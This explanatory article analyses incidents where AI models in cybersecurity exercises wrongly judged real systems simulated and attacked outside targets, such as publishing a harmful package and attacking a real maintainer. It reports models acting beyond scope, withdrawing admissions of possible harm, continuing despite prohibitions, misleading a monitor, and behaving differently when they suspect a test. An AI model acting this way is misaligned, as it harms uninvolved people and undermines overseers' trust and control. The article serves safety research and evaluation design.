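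Each exercise was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model has to find a secret hidden on a fictional organisation's computers. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. Nobody spoke to the models during that time, so they had to judge from the output of their own commands whether the systems they reached belonged to the exercise.

### Why the simulation hypothesis started ahead

A high prior on the simulation hypothesis was reasonable, because the developer had stated it and the exercises did begin in simulated networks. The hypothesis was also consistent with a lot of realistic detail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first account of the incidents, explains that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one.

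Training may have raised the prior further. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that this biases the models towards concluding that their situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated.

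But "this is a simulation" covers several possibilities with very different priors. The table uses invented figures for a model that finds it can reach many working public websites.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the observation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed exercise with some realistic details | 99.89% | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Exercise connected to the real internet by mistake | 0.1% | 1 | 91% |
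| Exercise with a replica of the whole internet | 0.01% | 1 | 9% |

A model can't use the developer's statement to tell a closed exercise from one with a mistaken connection, because Anthropic would have written the same prompt in both cases. Only the rarity of such mistakes favors the closed exercise, and they may not be very rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a later review of internal evaluations found misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

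Suppose the reasoner treats both kinds of simulation as one hypothesis with a prior of 99.9%, and assumes that any simulation would certainly produce what it observed. It then remains 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. Evidence can also fail to weaken a suspicion of deceit, if the reasoner assumes that a deceiver would produce whatever it observes.

### The same outputs, alone and in the run

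Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package in a public software repository. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if the repository was real, then decided that the internet it could see was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, its stated reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified the connections and that the systems' calendars showed 2026. The certificates were genuine, and real systems would also have shown 2026. When automated security scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

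Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence by showing each output from the run to separate instances of the model, without the preceding context. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly labelled the evidence as real for only about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address whether it was real for 27%.

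Part of this gap can be explained without bias. The separate instances hadn't seen the prompt describing a simulation, so even a perfect Bayesian could have reached a different conclusion in their place. Anthropic also asked those instances directly, whereas during the run it counted only spontaneous remarks. It doesn't report how the instances judged outputs from a genuine simulation. If they had called 79% of those real too, their judgments would carry no information about whether an output was real.

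Even a strong prior toward simulation can't justify treating signs of reality as further signs of simulation. If an output is twice as probable on a real system as in a simulation, ten independent such outputs multiply the odds in favor of reality by about 1,000. The outputs in this run weren't independent, but the run had nearly 1,900 actions.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its plan. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after software summarized the earlier context a second time, though it had fallen after the first summary.

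The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend in a separate incident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it attacked the maintainer of a public software project who was not involved in the exercise.

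In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) continued that run 25 times with simulated outputs. The longer Mythos 5 went on with the attack, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. They had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge how much more probable the new outputs were if the maintainer was connected to the exercise than if not. By its estimates, the outputs were evidence against a connection in 18 of the 25 runs and evidence for a connection in one.

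Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the answer "simulated". Most commonly, the model cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, but a real maintainer who uses such an assistant would be just as likely to have that file. Another argument was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, although the model had found the project by searching for that theme. A third was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In a few answers, the model treated agreement between independent websites about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation. Such agreement is evidence against a simulation, because a simulation is more likely to contain inconsistencies.

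### Changed statements, unchanged actions

If a model's view of its situation guides its actions, changing the evidence should change both. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of the original incident and letting Mythos 5 continue it. Adding signs of a real system at action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%.

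The 88% is the share of continuations in which the model mentioned the possibility, if only as a hedge, not the probability the model assigned to it. A reasoner whose estimate rose from 1% to 5% might act the same way at both estimates without being inconsistent. But at action 82 of the original run, Mythos 5 wrote that the attack would be wrong if the repository was real. In one continuation, it wrote that the repository looked real or was a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

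The model also changed its estimate without new evidence. When asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When then asked why it was proceeding in that case, it called the figure a lazy hedge and cut it to 1–2%. Anthropic asked the model such questions whenever it admitted some possibility of real harm. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

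An unambiguous statement had more effect. When Anthropic added a line to the latest output that identified the host as live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never continued with its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The position of a statement also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but 40% when it came three turns earlier. The reminder was just as relevant after three turns, so a Bayesian would have given it the same weight.

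This may be why AISI's edits had so little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that real people would suffer the consequences. With all 16 included, the model continued the attack in all 25 samples. When they added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it still continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

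### One model that tested and one that assumed

An internal research model in another of the four incidents did investigate whether its surroundings were real. It had reached the internet while looking for its target, which had shut down. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the question while running tests, which gave mixed results. For example, one certificate exactly matched the genuine published version, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet.

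In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of this evidence as real and 38% as simulated, while separate instances judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Testing a hypothesis evidently doesn't help much if the tester explains away the results.

Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the evidence was rarely enough to stop it. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company with a fictional one, and always stopped when Anthropic added a statement to its reasoning saying that the situation was real.

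When asked, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly said 89% of the time that its target was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. The target was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional company, so the model assumed it was in scope. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the target was a real company taking part by arrangement with the organisers, and a 25% probability that it was a real company with no connection to the exercise.

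More evidence that the company was real couldn't correct this mistake, because the model already expected a real company. When Anthropic inserted a record showing that the business was years old, the share of continuations in which the model accessed the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was forbidden reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies when a claim about the environment turns out to be false.

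An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption in the fourth incident. After trying and failing to abort the task, it treated outside systems as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated.

### False belief or biased reasoning?

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief that the models had formed "arguably reasonably", and considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers didn't yet know to what extent the model in their own incident had believed it was in a fictional test.

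By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said about them.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since biased reasoning can lead to a sincere false belief. But the September account explains more. A false belief alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 lowered its estimate when challenged, or why it didn't change its actions when it said the target might be real.

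The source of the bias is less clear. One possibility is a drive to complete the task. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, the model left them alone but always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic also trained another version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 (least biased) to 10 (most biased), this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

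A language model may also continue the pattern already in its context. After hundreds of remarks about "the simulation", another one is the most likely continuation. That would fit the finding that a reminder became much less effective after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the bias.

Anthropic warns that other language models graded most of these results and its researchers couldn't check every grade. It therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute percentages. Mythos 5's reports about itself are also unreliable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers it was told were private. Tools for reading the model's internal states gave weak evidence of doubts it hadn't written down, but these tools can produce false explanations.

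The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which in effect accepted the model's mistaken conclusion. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based only on that risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. For now, the detailed evidence comes from the models' developer and from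 AISI, which was investigating an incident in its own tests.

### Suspecting a test where there is none

The models in these incidents were right that they were in an exercise but wrong about where it ended. A model can also suspect a test when nobody is running one, as Gemini did when it read genuine news. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic, which was real use.

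In actual tests, models far more often voice suspicions that their situation isn't real. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's suspicion or recognition that it is being tested, is becoming common. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the run was for, it recognised such a test 45% of the time. More recent Claude models raised the possibility much more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

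A model can suspect a test in nearly every test and still be wrong most of the times it suspects one. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 95% of tests and 0.76% of ordinary conversations. Its suspicion multiplies the odds of a test by 125, but raises the probability only from 0.1% to 11%. This result is an illustration, because only the 0.76% comes from real use, and it measures suspicion of a simulation rather than of a test.

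How a model acts when it suspects its situation isn't real depends on what kind of fake it suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally didn't attack when they suspected an alignment evaluation. But in Anthropic's simulated exercises, models seemed more likely to take harmful actions when they believed a target was fake. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and the two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated.

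Both effects make test results hard to interpret. The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised an alignment test. They caused harm only after correctly concluding that nothing was real, so that harm doesn't show how they would treat real targets that looked the same.

### What a fair test would require

To test the simulation hypothesis fairly, a reasoner needs a specific version of it. It should compare that version, such as a replica of the internet, with a closed exercise and an accidental connection to the real internet. Before looking at the evidence, it should write down which observations each possibility would make likely and which would count against it. It should base its prior for an accidental connection on how often testers make that mistake.

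Someone with no stake in the task should then judge the evidence. A separate instance of the model could do this by estimating how much more probable each output is on a real system than in a simulation, as AISI's grader did for the maintainer's connection to the exercise. Researchers would also need to test this instance on outputs whose origin they know, to measure how reliable its judgments are. If it called 79% of real outputs real, but also 20% of simulated ones, each verdict of "real" would have a Bayes factor of about 4. Outputs with a common cause, such as one working internet connection, shouldn't count as independent evidence.

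To test how models handle evidence about whether their situation is real, researchers would have to record statements and actions separately and keep new evidence at the same place in the context across conditions. They should also let the model stop without penalty, so that it has no reason to prefer one answer. Some of the systems must be real, because a model that always answers "simulated" would always be right in a fully simulated exercise. Researchers can't let models attack real targets, but they could mix harmless tasks on real systems with close simulated copies and measure how well models tell them apart.
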